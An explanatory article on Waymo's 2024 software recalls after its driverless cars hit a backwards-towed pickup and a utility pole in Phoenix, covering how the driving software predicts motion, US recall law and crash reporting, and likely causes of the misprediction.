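# Waymo's 2024 software recalls after collisions with a towed pickup truck and a utility pole

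## How a driverless car decides what to avoid, and what a software recall is

Waymo is an American company, formerly Google's self-driving car unit, that runs taxis with no human driver. In 2024 it twice recalled the software that drives them. The first recall came after two of its cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck on the same day in December 2023, while a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The second came after a car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of the three collisions. The remedy each time was new software, plus a new map in the second case, and Waymo had installed it on every affected car before filing the recall.

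Both cases involve how a driverless car chooses its path and the recall law that Congress wrote in the 1960s for cars with human drivers.

### Passing a parked van

The hardware and software that do the driving make up the automated driving system, or ADS. The 2024 recalls concern Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. Engineers usually describe ADS software as a chain of parts called perception, prediction and the planner. These parts are less clearly separated in a real system, but Waymo's recall reports use much the same terms, and the chain is accurate enough for following them.

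A driverless car traveling at 25 miles per hour might come up behind a delivery van parked at the curb and half blocking a two-way city street.

Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses) take measurements many times a second. The first step, perception, turns these into a list of objects, each with an estimated type, position, heading and speed. The van is listed as a stationary "vehicle", a box about six meters long pointing along the street. Perception can also attach other estimates. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) shows that the company's system gives objects a "damage score", and that a low score on a pole was one of the conditions for the alley collision. Some grading of this kind is hard to avoid because streets are full of things a car can safely touch, such as drifting plastic bags and overhanging leaves, and a car that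 braked hard for every one of them would risk being hit from behind.

The prediction software then estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. The van will most likely stay put, with a small chance that it pulls out. An oncoming car sixty meters away will probably hold its speed and reach the narrow stretch in about four seconds.

The planner chooses the car's path and speed. It might compare stopping behind the van, swinging out at once, and slowing down to let the oncoming car through before swinging out. It discards any option that would bring the car too close to another road user, then compares the rest on progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The planner checks the car's path against the forecast positions of anything that moves, because the present positions will be out of date by the time the car arrives.

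The car repeats the whole calculation a fraction of a second later with new measurements, which corrects many mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that the van will pull out, the next few rounds will show that the van has not moved, and the car will continue. Repetition helps much less when the same error recurs every round, because the planner keeps choosing a path that would be safe only if the wrong prediction were true. Waymo placed the fault behind the first recall at the prediction stage, writing in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its system may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle".

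The car also relies on a stored map, which the company prepares in advance. The map records features that do not change from hour to hour, including lanes, curbs, crossings, and what Waymo calls hard road edges, which are lines that mark a boundary of the surface the car may drive on. In the van scene, the map supplies the center line the car will have to cross and the far curb it must not reach. If a pole stands behind a hard road edge, the planner has a reason to avoid the pole whatever score perception has given it. If the pole stands on the drivable surface with no line around it, the car lacks this protection. Waymo listed the missing line as part of the defect in its second recall, and repaired the map as well as the software.

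### Written and unwritten requirements

A requirement is a written statement of what the system must do in a given situation. An invented example for the van is "When passing a stationary vehicle, keep at least one meter away from it, or slow to walking pace." Engineers can design the system to meet this requirement, testers can check whether it does, and reviewers can notice what the requirement leaves out, such as what to do if the van's door opens.

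Requirements apply within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes the ODD of Waymo's driverless service at the time of the first crashes. The service ran day and night within fixed areas of its cities, in parking lots and on non-freeway roads with speed limits up to 50 miles per hour. The ODD included light rain and light fog but not heavy rain, thick fog or blowing sand. It had been narrower three years earlier. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), also written for the company, describes driverless operation in one part of greater Phoenix, on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour.

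These descriptions set limits on places, roads and weather. They do not list the objects a car may meet there, and it is hard to see how they could. Once a company includes a street in the ODD, its car has to handle whatever appears on that street, including things nobody thought to write a requirement for.

Much of that coping falls to learned components, and here the idea of a requirement gets slippery. Nobody writes down rules by which such a component recognizes a van or forecasts its motion. Engineers collect examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ (say, a few seconds of sensor data) with the right answer $y_i$ (what the object was, or where it went next), and adjust the component $f$ until its average error over all $N$ examples is as small as they can make it:

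$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong a single answer is. Training minimizes only the average, so a situation counts in proportion to how often it appears. If an odd arrangement of vehicles makes up one example in 100,000, and the component does ten times worse on it than on everything else, the average rises by less than a hundredth of one percent. The arrangement therefore has almost no influence on training, and it has none if it appears in no example.

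In this sense the examples act as an unwritten requirement, setting what anyone can reasonably expect the component to handle, as a specification does elsewhere. The parallel is loose because learned components often do well on cases that resemble their examples without matching them, so a gap in the data does not guarantee a failure. Engineers can also give rare cases extra weight or stage them on a test track. But a gap in a dataset is much harder to find than a gap in a document. A reviewer can read a few hundred requirements and ask about the van's door, but nobody can read millions of driving scenes that way, so a gap may be found only when a test or a crash exposes it.

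According to Schwall and colleagues, when a trained operator took over from one of Waymo's test cars, the company simulated what would have happened otherwise and added the event to a library of scenarios it could use to test later software. Such a library can be listed and searched, unlike the inside of a learned component, but its road scenarios are based on situations the fleet has already encountered.

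### What American law means by a recall

Legally, a recall is essentially a manufacturer's formal notice that its product has a safety defect, together with a remedy, which need not involve a trip to the dealer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, enforces the rules.

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which holds the federal statutes on transportation, defines a defect almost circularly, as including any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material". It defines motor vehicle safety more usefully, as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in them. A recall for a safety defect therefore requires both a defect and an unreasonable risk.

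NHTSA (2016) issued guidance on how this applies to self-driving cars. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets its own powers. Under that interpretation, software and software updates count as motor vehicle equipment. The agency can establish a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in the performance record, even if nobody knows their cause. If engineers do know the cause, a software defect exists even if nothing has yet failed on the road.

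Whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk depends on the crashes it is likely to cause if it isn't fixed. Normally the expected number has to be more than negligible. For a grave hazard, however, NHTSA relied on a 1977 appeals court ruling about General Motors carburetors that could catch fire, which held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be too many. Rarity and low severity are legitimate arguments against a recall, and Waymo stressed both when it reported the towed-truck collisions. But NHTSA weighs them against other factors, including the part of the vehicle involved and whether the cause is known.

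NHTSA's power over defects applies whether or not a federal standard covers how an automated car should drive. It is also nearly the only power the agency has over automated driving. Michael Brooks of the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety said in *Waymo self-driving cars probed by government over crashes* (Krisher, 2024) that opening investigations and seeking recalls was all NHTSA could do at that point to enforce safety on automated vehicles.

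The notice is called a Part 573 report, after a part of the federal regulations. Under the 2015 edition of the rule, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), a manufacturer must file within five working days after it or the agency determines that a defect is safety-related. The manufacturer must identify the affected products and explain how they differ from those it is leaving out. It must also give their number and the share it believes to be defective, describe the defect and the risk, list the events that led to its decision, and describe the remedy. Waymo put the share at 100 percent both times because every car ran the same flawed release.

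These reports are the best public evidence on the two Waymo cases, but in both of them Waymo left the standard form's field for the cause of the defect as "NR" (not reported). The defect descriptions cover the circumstances in which the software could fail and some of the mechanism, but include little about why the software was built or trained in a way that let it fail there.

### Filing after the repair

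Carmakers can now update a car's software wirelessly, or "over the air", and for a while it was debatable whether such a fix required a recall. In the autumn of 2021, NHTSA challenged Tesla on this point. While the agency was investigating a dozen crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system had hit parked emergency vehicles, Tesla had sent its cars an update that improved their detection of emergency vehicles' flashing lights. It had not filed a recall, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) reports. NHTSA (2021) told the company in a letter that any manufacturer whose over-the-air update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must "timely file an accompanying recall notice". Such a defect requires a recall even if it is quick and easy to fix.

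This is why Waymo's filings can seem out of order. It updated its cars between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024, but filed the first recall in February. As worded, Part 573 counts the five days from when the manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, and Waymo dated that determination to a February 7 meeting of its internal Safety Board. The letter to Tesla uses a stricter standard, under which the five days start when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. Under that wording, a company that has already written, tested and shipped a fix might have a harder time explaining why it had not yet determined that a defect existed.

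In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer has to find the owners, warn them and persuade them to have the work done. Waymo owned every affected car and had never sold one, so it could repair the whole fleet on its own schedule, and it told NHTSA that no notices to owners or dealers were needed. The filing still served the other stated purpose of Part 573, which is to inform the regulator. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) similarly described the filing as a way to tell the public about an update already under way.

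"Voluntary" here means that NHTSA had not ordered the recall. A company that finds a safety defect must still report it. However, the 2015 edition of Part 573 applies to vehicles and equipment "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", and those words don't clearly cover a driving system that its maker owns, operates and has never sold. A company might have tried to argue that it owed no report, but Waymo wrote in both reports that it was filing to fulfill its notification obligations.

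### Crash reports and their limits

NHTSA learns of most problems with automated cars from crash reports, which its Standing General Order has required companies to file since 2021 for crashes involving automated driving systems. The second amended order, in force at the time of both Waymo cases, took effect on May 15, 2023, according to a legal briefing by Walters and Watkins (2023). It required a company to report a crash on a public road that caused any property damage, injury or death if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA called these crashes a primary source of information about potential defects.

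The company writes the report, and NHTSA publishes it without any finding about fault or cause. The published version may be missing the three fields most useful for reconstructing a software failure. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objected that the order, as amended in June 2025, lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. Crashes are also hard to count because, NHTSA warns, several companies may report the same crash with different details. The reports leave out miles driven, so they cannot be used on their own to calculate a crash rate.

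### Waymo's service in late 2023

Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles when its cars hit the towed truck. The first recall covered 444 driving systems that could operate without a driver. The fleet had driven 7.14 million miles without a driver by the end of October 2023, and by February 2024 Waymo reported totals of over 10 million miles and one million rides.

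Waymo claimed at the time that its cars crashed much less than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues first released their comparison in December 2023. In the October 2024 revision, Waymo's cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers in the same areas, and in 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, against 4.68. The injury figure is based on about four crashes, and the reduction was statistically significant for San Francisco and for the three cities together, but not for Phoenix alone. Kusano and colleagues also cautioned that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself show that a system is free of unreasonable risk. Software can have a low average crash rate over millions of ordinary miles and still have a fault that appears only with one rare arrangement of objects.

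Waymo's cars had seemed particularly good at avoiding fixed objects. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues examined 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator in the driver's seat. They found no case of a Waymo car leaving the road, rolling over or hitting a fixed object, either in reality or in their simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in. Crashes of those types made up 20 percent of all collisions in the United States.

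## December 2023 to February 2024: two cars hit the same towed truck, and the first recall

On the morning of Monday, December 11, 2023, a tow truck was heading south through Phoenix, pulling a backward-facing pickup truck that hung out to the right at an angle. The street had two southbound lanes and, to their left, a center lane shared by both directions for left turns. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the center lane, so the pickup stuck out into the nearer southbound lane. A Waymo car with no driver or riders came up from behind in that lane, and the front left of the car hit the pickup.

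The tow truck drove on. Minutes later it was going east on a road with the same layout, still in the turn lane with the pickup at an angle. A second empty Waymo car came up from behind and also hit the pickup with its front left.

Nearly all the public detail about these contacts comes from Waymo. The company sent NHTSA a crash report on each one, then described both again in its recall report and blog post of February 2024. The official copies of the crash reports belong to an archive of data from before June 16, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis, reprints the entries one to a page. The main ones, from Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7013* on the first contact and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6878* on the second, are these:

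| | First contact | Second contact |
|---|---|---|
| Time listed | 10:25 a.m. | 10:27 a.m. |
| Direction of travel | South | East |
| Waymo car's speed | 35 mph | 23 mph |
| Place | Street, away from an intersection | Intersection |
| Weather | Clear | Clear |
| Inside the ODD | Yes | Yes |
| Report to NHTSA | Monthly report, January 2024 | 5-day report, December 2023 |

Bad weather or an unapproved road therefore explains neither contact.

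Some press accounts differ from Waymo's. Valdes-Dapena's CNN article, *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck*, reverses the lanes, with the pickup's front end sticking out into the turn lane. In Waymo's version, the pickup was blocking part of the lane the Waymo car was using. Valdes-Dapena also wrote that the cars misinterpreted their camera images. Waymo's accounts mention only that the cars wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

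It is less clear whether the tow truck driver stopped after the second collision. The Autopian, a site for car enthusiasts, reported in *Two Self-Driving Waymo Taxis Get Confused By A Pickup Being Towed Backwards* that the driver did. Waymo did not mention a stop in its filings, but it listed the Phoenix police as investigating the second collision, which would be consistent with the driver having stopped.

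### Reconciling the speeds and times

In the recall report, Waymo told NHTSA that both contacts had "low relative speeds", which seems odd beside crash reports listing 35 and 23 mph. The figures measure different things. Under the definitions in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the speed entry is the reporting company's own car's speed at the time of the incident. When two vehicles are moving in the same direction, the force of the contact depends on the difference between their speeds:

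$$v_{\text{closing}} = v_{\text{Waymo}} - v_{\text{tow truck}}$$

NHTSA's form has no entry for the other vehicle's speed, so the published data cannot show how low the impact speed was. As an illustration, if the tow truck was going 30 mph when the first car hit the pickup at 35 mph, the closing speed was 5 mph. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the energy available to do damage would be about 2 percent of the energy if the same car hit a parked truck at 35 mph.

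The Autopian, drawing on the technology site TechCrunch, described the damage as minor and limited to bumpers and a sensor, which fits a gentle contact. Waymo had to file a 5-day report on the second collision because a vehicle left on a tow truck. That vehicle was probably the Waymo car, since the pickup was already on a tow truck. The tow doesn't necessarily mean the damage was serious, because a driverless car with a broken sensor may be unfit to drive itself back to the depot even if its bodywork is barely marked.

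The listed times of the two contacts are two minutes apart, but Waymo wrote "several minutes" in both the recall report and the crash report that lists the second contact at 10:27. The form records only whole minutes. If Waymo dropped the seconds from both times, the real gap was more than one minute but less than three, which is still shorter than most people mean by "several". One of the listed times may also be slightly wrong.

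A two-minute gap between the collisions is physically possible. At 23 to 35 mph, the tow truck would have travelled roughly a mile in that time, far enough to turn left from a southbound street onto an eastbound one and meet another Waymo car.

The hour of the crashes is uncertain. NHTSA asks for local time, but Waymo labeled both times "PT", for Pacific time, and Phoenix is an hour ahead of California in December. The first contact therefore happened at either 10:25 or 11:25 Phoenix time.

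### What the second contact adds

A dirty sensor, a badly calibrated camera or unlucky timing might explain a single collision of this kind. The second collision makes these explanations much less likely, because it involved a different car in a different place, with a different heading and speed. The two cars shared the same software, which every other driverless Waymo car was also running.

If each car that came up behind the pickup had a one-in-ten chance of hitting it, two hits in two encounters would happen one time in a hundred. A fault that made a collision likely every time fits far better. This rough calculation assumes there were only two encounters. Waymo's accounts do not cover whether other cars in its fleet followed the tow truck that morning without hitting the pickup, and a few safe passes would weaken the inference. Even then, a fault in one particular car would be an unlikely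 explanation, because two different cars hit the pickup.

The second collision is much less informative about how often a Waymo car will meet such a truck, because both cars hit the same one. Waymo called the situation "exceptionally rare" and wrote that further analysis had confirmed this, but it gave no figure. Going by Waymo's public mileage totals for October and February, the fleet had probably driven about 8 million driverless miles by the day of the crashes. That gives a crude estimate of one such truck per 8 million miles, but it is based on a single event. The upper end of the standard 95 percent confidence interval for a count of one is above five, or roughly one truck every 1.5 million miles. The count also leaves out any encounters that ended without a collision.

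The fleet was driving roughly 800,000 miles a month that winter, so the higher rate would mean one encounter about every two months. A fleet ten times the size would have more than one a week. Valdes-Dapena made the general point that unusual situations, though uncommon by definition, come up with some frequency because Americans and self-driving cars drive so many miles a day.

In principle, a warning about the first contact could have helped the second car avoid the truck. NHTSA notes that some manufacturers get detailed crash data almost immediately, and Waymo may well have known about the first contact before the second. But Waymo did not mention any alert between the cars or instruction from its staff in its crash reports, recall report or blog post.

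Two minutes also left little time to respond. Waymo needed nine days to develop and test a fix and begin installing it, so the only useful response that morning would have been to order other cars to keep away. Cars can avoid a fallen tree if its location is marked on their map, but this hazard was moving and had just changed direction. A person or program would have had to recognize that the danger was the pickup and not the street, then either track the pickup or stop every Waymo car nearby. Stopping cars after one light collision that nobody yet understood would be drastic, though there is a better case for it after two similar collisions.

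### From the first talk with NHTSA to the recall

Waymo told the Phoenix police and the Arizona Department of Public Safety about both collisions on the day they happened. Staff referred the collisions to the company's Field Safety process, and engineers started work on an expedited software update.

On December 15 Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA, a step it called proactive in its recall report. This was early notice of the first collision, which Waymo included in its monthly report in January, but it was less remarkable for the second. The second collision involved a tow-away, so Waymo had to report it within five days. The 5-day report, which Waymo filed in December, also mentions the first collision, so NHTSA would soon have learned of both anyway.

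Waymo spoke to the agency again on December 20, the day it began installing the new software. It finished the installation on January 12. Because the taxi service ran without interruption, some cars drove with the old software for up to 32 days after the collisions.

Waymo spoke with NHTSA three more times, on January 17, February 5 and February 7. It wrote that it had "carefully considered points raised by NHTSA", but did not describe them. Every car already had the fix, so they were presumably discussing whether the old software counted as a safety defect, which would require Waymo to file a recall report.

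Waymo's Safety Board decided that a report was warranted on February 7, the same day as the last of these conversations. (The form's date of "2/7/2023", ten months before the crashes, is clearly a misprint.) Waymo attributed the decision to the "unique characteristics of these collisions" without identifying them. Since rarity and low severity both counted against a recall, the most obvious remaining characteristic is that two cars made the same mistake within minutes, though NHTSA's arguments may have mattered just as much.

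NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter to Waymo dated February 14, acknowledges the original recall report, dated February 13. February 13 was four working days after the Safety Board's decision, within the limit of five, and Waymo announced the recall on its blog that day. Insurance Journal (2024) gave a later filing date, February 15, and the published version of the report is dated February 16.

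In the letter, NHTSA told Waymo to amend the report to include the part number, name and description of the component involved, and to explain how the recalled systems differed from similar ones and how Waymo had decided which to include. In the amended version of February 16, Waymo named the component as the software in its fifth-generation ADS before the driverless release of December 20, 2023, and entered "N/A" for the part number. It had identified the 444 affected systems from its information about which vehicles could drive without a human and what software each had. It gave production dates for them starting on March 17, 2022.

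Waymo again left the field for the cause blank in the amended report. This does not seem to break any rule, since the 2015 edition of Part 573 does not list the cause as a separate item. NHTSA would have had to ask why the software mispredicted the pickup's motion. If it did so in one of its five conversations with Waymo, the answer is not in the filing.

### Disputes over blame and rarity

The Independent's *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* noted that this was the first recall of Waymo's robotaxi fleet. It came at a bad time for the industry. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise lost its California permits after officials found it had not been open with them about the dragging.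 Days before Waymo announced its recall, a crowd in San Francisco set one of its cars on fire. Tech Brew's *AV sector hits latest speed bump with Waymo incident in Phoenix* described the recall as another setback for the sector, but noted that Waymo had so far escaped much of the scrutiny its competitors faced.

Gilboy (2024), in *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes*, judged that Waymo had handled the matter responsibly, and contrasted its openness with Cruise's withholding of evidence and Tesla's long fight with NHTSA over driver monitoring. Gilboy also thought responsibility for the crashes was arguably shared. Gilboy wrote that the tow truck had "reportedly fled the scene", but Waymo wrote only that the truck did not pull over or stop. A tow truck driver might not notice a light knock to a pickup bouncing along behind the truck.

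Waymo's wording about the tow truck became more critical over time. In the crash reports of December and January, it wrote that the truck was traveling straight in the middle turn lane. In the February recall report, it wrote that the truck was doing so "improperly". In the blog post, it criticized the towing rather than the choice of lane, describing the pickup as "being improperly towed". Quartz objected that this put some of the blame on the pickup rather than on Waymo's software. That is a fair criticism of the phrase but a little harsh on the whole post, in which Waymo also stated that its car had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. Whether the tow truck driver broke a rule matters for deciding who pays for the damage, but much less for the recall, because a car on public roads has to cope with other people's bad driving.

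In a note inside The Autopian's article, an editor disputed that the situation was rare, arguing that such things happen on the roads every day and that no human driver would have been confused by a truck going backwards on a tow hook. "We can call them 'edge cases,' but really they're just cases," the editor wrote. One reader agreed from experience, commenting that a 1964 Ford pickup with an automatic transmission had to travel either on a flatbed or backwards.

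This is convincing about backwards towing, but Waymo's description of the defect is narrower. It covers only a towed vehicle whose rearmost wheels are steered well to one side and which stays both at an angle to the tow truck and out of line behind it. Pickups are probably towed backwards through Phoenix every day without sticking out into the next lane. The editor's point about human drivers is stronger. A driver following the pickup would not need to predict its path very well to see that part of it was in their lane and slow down.

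The Autopian also suggested that when two cars crash in the same way minutes apart, a company might consider shutting down its service until it has a fix. By the crude mileage estimate, the expected number of further encounters with such a truck in the 32 days before the last car got its update was about 0.1, or about 0.6 at the high end of the range. If Waymo knew the fault was confined to one odd kind of towing, that was a weak reason to stop a taxi service in three cities, given how mild the collisions were. But Waymo may not have known that on the afternoon of December 11, and the case for a pause was strongest in the days before engineers found the fault.

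The article's last complaint was that Waymo had only learned about one more strange situation and "stuck that in the training files", when its cars needed a general ability to handle surprises. That may be right, but readers can't check it from the recall report, because in the entry for how the new software differed from the old, Waymo wrote only that the remedy came in a new release.

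## Why the software mispredicted the towed truck

Waymo did not explain in its recall report or blog post why its software mispredicted the pickup's motion, but its defect description covers only towed vehicles whose rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle applied". That condition is enough to work out how the pickup moved, which narrows down the ways a forecast could have gone wrong. NHTSA's summary omits the axle condition and refers only to "a towed vehicle", which makes the defect look much broader than Waymo described.

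### A truck that travels at an angle

Many tow trucks lift one end of a vehicle and let the other end roll. Waymo did not describe the equipment, but the pickup was facing backwards and its trailing wheels could steer, so the tow truck was presumably holding up the pickup's rear wheels. In that case, the "rearmost axle" was the pickup's own front axle, which its steering wheel controls. If those wheels were pointing to one side when the driver hooked up the pickup, a steering lock could have kept them there for the whole trip.

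A tire with good grip rolls in the direction it points and resists sliding sideways. Suppose the tow truck drives straight. Let $v$ be the speed of the hitch (the point where the tow truck holds the pickup), $L$ the distance from the hitch to the axle on the ground, $\psi$ the angle between the pickup's body and the direction of travel, and $\delta$ the steer angle. The wheels on the ground then point at an angle $\psi+\delta$ to the direction of travel.

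Two motions could push those wheels sideways. The tow truck's forward pull contributes $v\sin(\psi+\delta)$, and the swing of the body around the hitch contributes $L\cos\delta$ times the rate of swing. If the tires do not slip, the two must cancel:

$$v\sin(\psi+\delta) + L\cos\delta\,\frac{d\psi}{dt} = 0$$

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\frac{v\,\sin(\psi+\delta)}{L\cos\delta}$$

The body stops swinging when $\psi = -\delta$ and the wheels point straight down the road. If a bump knocks the body away from this angle, it gradually returns, with the difference shrinking by almost two-thirds over each $L\cos\delta$ of road. The pickup therefore moves straight ahead with its body at a constant angle to the road and its trailing axle displaced sideways by $L\sin\delta$.

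An ordinary trailer's wheels cannot steer, so $\delta = 0$ and the equation becomes $d\psi/dt = -v\sin\psi/L$. The tractor-trailer model in *A Geometric Approach to On-road Motion Planning* (2020) reduces to the same equation on a straight road, where the angle decays to zero. An ordinary trailer is therefore out of line with its truck only during a bend and for a few meters afterwards. The pickup was out of line all the time, which is presumably why Waymo used the word "persistent" in both of its accounts.

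The pickup's actual steer angle is not public. For a pickup with $L$ = 3.6 meters, roughly the wheelbase of a full-size model, and a steer angle of 20 degrees, the trailing axle would run about 1.2 meters to one side of the hitch. The pickup would settle into this position within about 10 meters of towing, at any speed.

That is enough to block part of the next lane. If the pickup was 2 meters wide with a bumper 0.9 meters beyond the axle, and the tow truck was in the middle of a 3.5-meter turn lane, the outer corner of the bumper would have stuck out about 0.7 meters into the Waymo car's lane. A 2-meter-wide car in the middle of that lane would have just about touched it. At 10 degrees, the corner would barely have reached the lane line. These dimensions are guesses, but they suggest that "significant" meant an angle closer to 20 degrees than 5.

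A car on its own four wheels cannot keep traveling at an angle to its body without skidding, because its rear wheels always point along the body and its rear axle has to move in that direction. The same is true of an ordinary trailer's axle, even in a bend. The pickup could travel at an angle because its rear wheels were off the ground.

### What a motion predictor has to go on

*Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, divides predictors into two types. Some work directly from camera images and lidar measurements, while others start from a processed summary of the scene, consisting of a map and the recent history of each road user.

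Waymo researchers described a predictor that works from such a summary in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). For each road user at each moment, it takes in a position, a heading, a velocity and the dimensions of a box around the object. It also takes in road lines, with their directions and types, and the recent state of the traffic lights. It then generates future motion as a series of small displacements, one step at a time, much as a language model generates words. The inputs don't include the angle of a vehicle's front wheels or whether one vehicle is towing another. The predictor would have to infer both from how the boxes move.

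Waymo has not published which predictor its cars were running in December 2023, so this research is only a guide. Almost any predictor of this kind can use an object's past track, its heading and the lane it is in. Unlike with most traffic, these suggested different paths for the pickup.

The pickup's past track was the most reliable guide to where it would go. The simplest predictor, called constant velocity, assumes that an object will keep moving at its present speed and in its present direction. It ignores which way the object is facing, and it would have predicted the pickup's path almost perfectly, because every part of the pickup was moving straight ahead at the speed of the tow truck. Constant velocity is a poor predictor in general, though, because it cannot anticipate a turn.

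Heading helps predict when a car will leave its lane, since the car usually points out of the lane first. *Visual Perception System for Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes a fast predictor that uses the direction each object faces and assumes the object's momentum stays constant over a short interval. It also treats the paths of different objects as independent, which is reasonable for two cars in traffic but wrong for a tow truck and its load.

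Heading can also affect a predictor less visibly. Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* that engineers commonly shift the whole scene to center it on the object being predicted, then rotate it so that the object faces a standard direction. The predictor then doesn't have to learn separately about cars driving north, south, east and west. However, the heading also sets the angle at which the predictor receives everything else in the scene, including the lanes and the object's own track.

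A vehicle's lane is a strong hint about where it will go because most drivers follow theirs. *Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving with a Lane Heading Auxiliary Loss* (2020) trains a model with a penalty that grows when a predicted path departs from the direction of the nearest lane. This cue was ambiguous for the pickup, which was in two lanes at once. Both lanes ran straight ahead, which was the correct prediction, but the tow truck was in a lane meant for left turns, where a vehicle would normally be expected to slow down and turn.

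### A lane that seemed about to clear

Suppose a predictor gave the pickup's heading too much weight. The pickup's trailing end hung out to the right, so a line along its body from the trailing end to the hitch pointed forward and to the left, away from the Waymo car's lane. At 10 meters per second (about 22 mph, close to the second Waymo car's speed), the pickup would really travel 30 meters straight ahead in three seconds. Extrapolating along its body at 20 degrees gives

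$$30\cos 20^\circ \approx 28\ \text{m forward}, \qquad 30\sin 20^\circ \approx 10\ \text{m to the left}$$

The forecast is wrong by 10 meters, and the error is dangerous because the forecast shows the pickup leaving the lane at 3.4 meters per second. A planner using it would plan for the lane to clear soon.

To a car approaching from behind, the towed pickup would have looked like a vehicle moving over to turn left. That is usually what is happening when a vehicle is mostly in the center turn lane and angled toward it, with one corner still in the travel lane. Human drivers often keep going because they expect the corner to clear the lane before they reach it. A learned predictor's training data would have included many such scenes, but probably very few pickups on a tow hook with their wheels turned.

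Repeating the calculation would also do little to help the planner. Suppose it was willing to pass once the pickup had moved a meter to the left, and the forecast showed that happening in 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 5 mph, the gap would shrink by only about two-thirds of a meter in that time. Until the gap was that small, every new forecast would show the pickup out of the way before the car arrived. A low closing speed makes this worse because the forecast gives the pickup more time to move. A planner would normally also keep a following distance from a vehicle in its own lane, and Waymo has not explained why that did not keep the cars back.

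The software probably did not simply extrapolate the pickup's path in the direction its body pointed. The cars had presumably been tracking the pickup for several seconds, during which it did not move left at all. The predictor in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* takes in a few seconds of history, and any predictor that used its history well would have accounted for the lack of leftward movement. More plausibly, a learned predictor had this history but had learned to give more weight to heading.

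The software may instead have recognized the pair as a towing vehicle and its load, and applied a model of an ordinary trailer, which would lead to nearly the same forecast. Xu, Kingston and Djuric developed such a model at the self-driving truck company Aurora and describe it in *Improved Tracking of Articulated Vehicles in Self-Driving Applications Using Phantom Observations*. The model assumes that the trailer's rear wheels do not steer. If the trailer is at an angle while the truck drives straight, the model predicts that the trailer will swing back into line. With the dimensions used above and a speed of 10 meters per second, the angle would fall from 20 degrees to just over 1 degree in one second. The software would again expect the lane to clear soon, and it would restart the forecast each time the pickup failed to swing in.

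Waymo's wording does not settle which explanation is right. Its blog post attributes the misprediction to the "persistent orientation mismatch" of the pickup and tow truck "combination". This phrase compares the two vehicles with each other, which slightly favors the explanation that the software had identified them as connected. But on a straight road, the angle between the pickup and the tow truck is the same as the angle between the pickup's heading and its direction of motion, so the phrase would describe either fault. The steered axle doesn't distinguish the explanations, since an ordinary trailer would cause no trouble under either one.

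The software may instead have treated the pickup and the tow truck as two unconnected vehicles. Xu and colleagues show an example from their own data in which a tracker follows a tractor and its trailer as separate, overlapping boxes and projects them along different paths, though the two were moving together. An unconnected pickup about a meter behind a tow truck would appear to be tailgating, and a predictor might forecast that it would brake, turn or change lanes. A forecast of braking should have made the Waymo car slow down, so this explanation fits the collisions only if the software predicted that the pickup would leave the lane.

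The software may have mistaken the pickup for an oncoming vehicle. The pickup's front end faced back toward the Waymo cars, angled to their left or right depending on their position in the lane. A forecast based on that orientation would have the pickup moving toward the car. This should make the planner brake hard, which doesn't fit well with a slow rear-end contact, unless the software discarded the forecast because it was inconsistent with the pickup's measured motion.

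A tracker could also have drawn one large box around both vehicles. Xu and colleagues tested this on turning trucks and found that, compared with separate boxes, a single box made the error in the trailer's location 3.7 times as large and the error in its orientation 6.6 times as large. With a misplaced box, the software could easily miss a corner sticking into the next lane. But this would be mainly a perception fault, and Waymo blamed the motion forecast.

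### How predictors fail on unusual inputs

No published test appears to have used a vehicle towed backward with its wheels turned, but researchers have measured how well prediction models perform in scenes unlike their training examples and with misleading vehicle headings.

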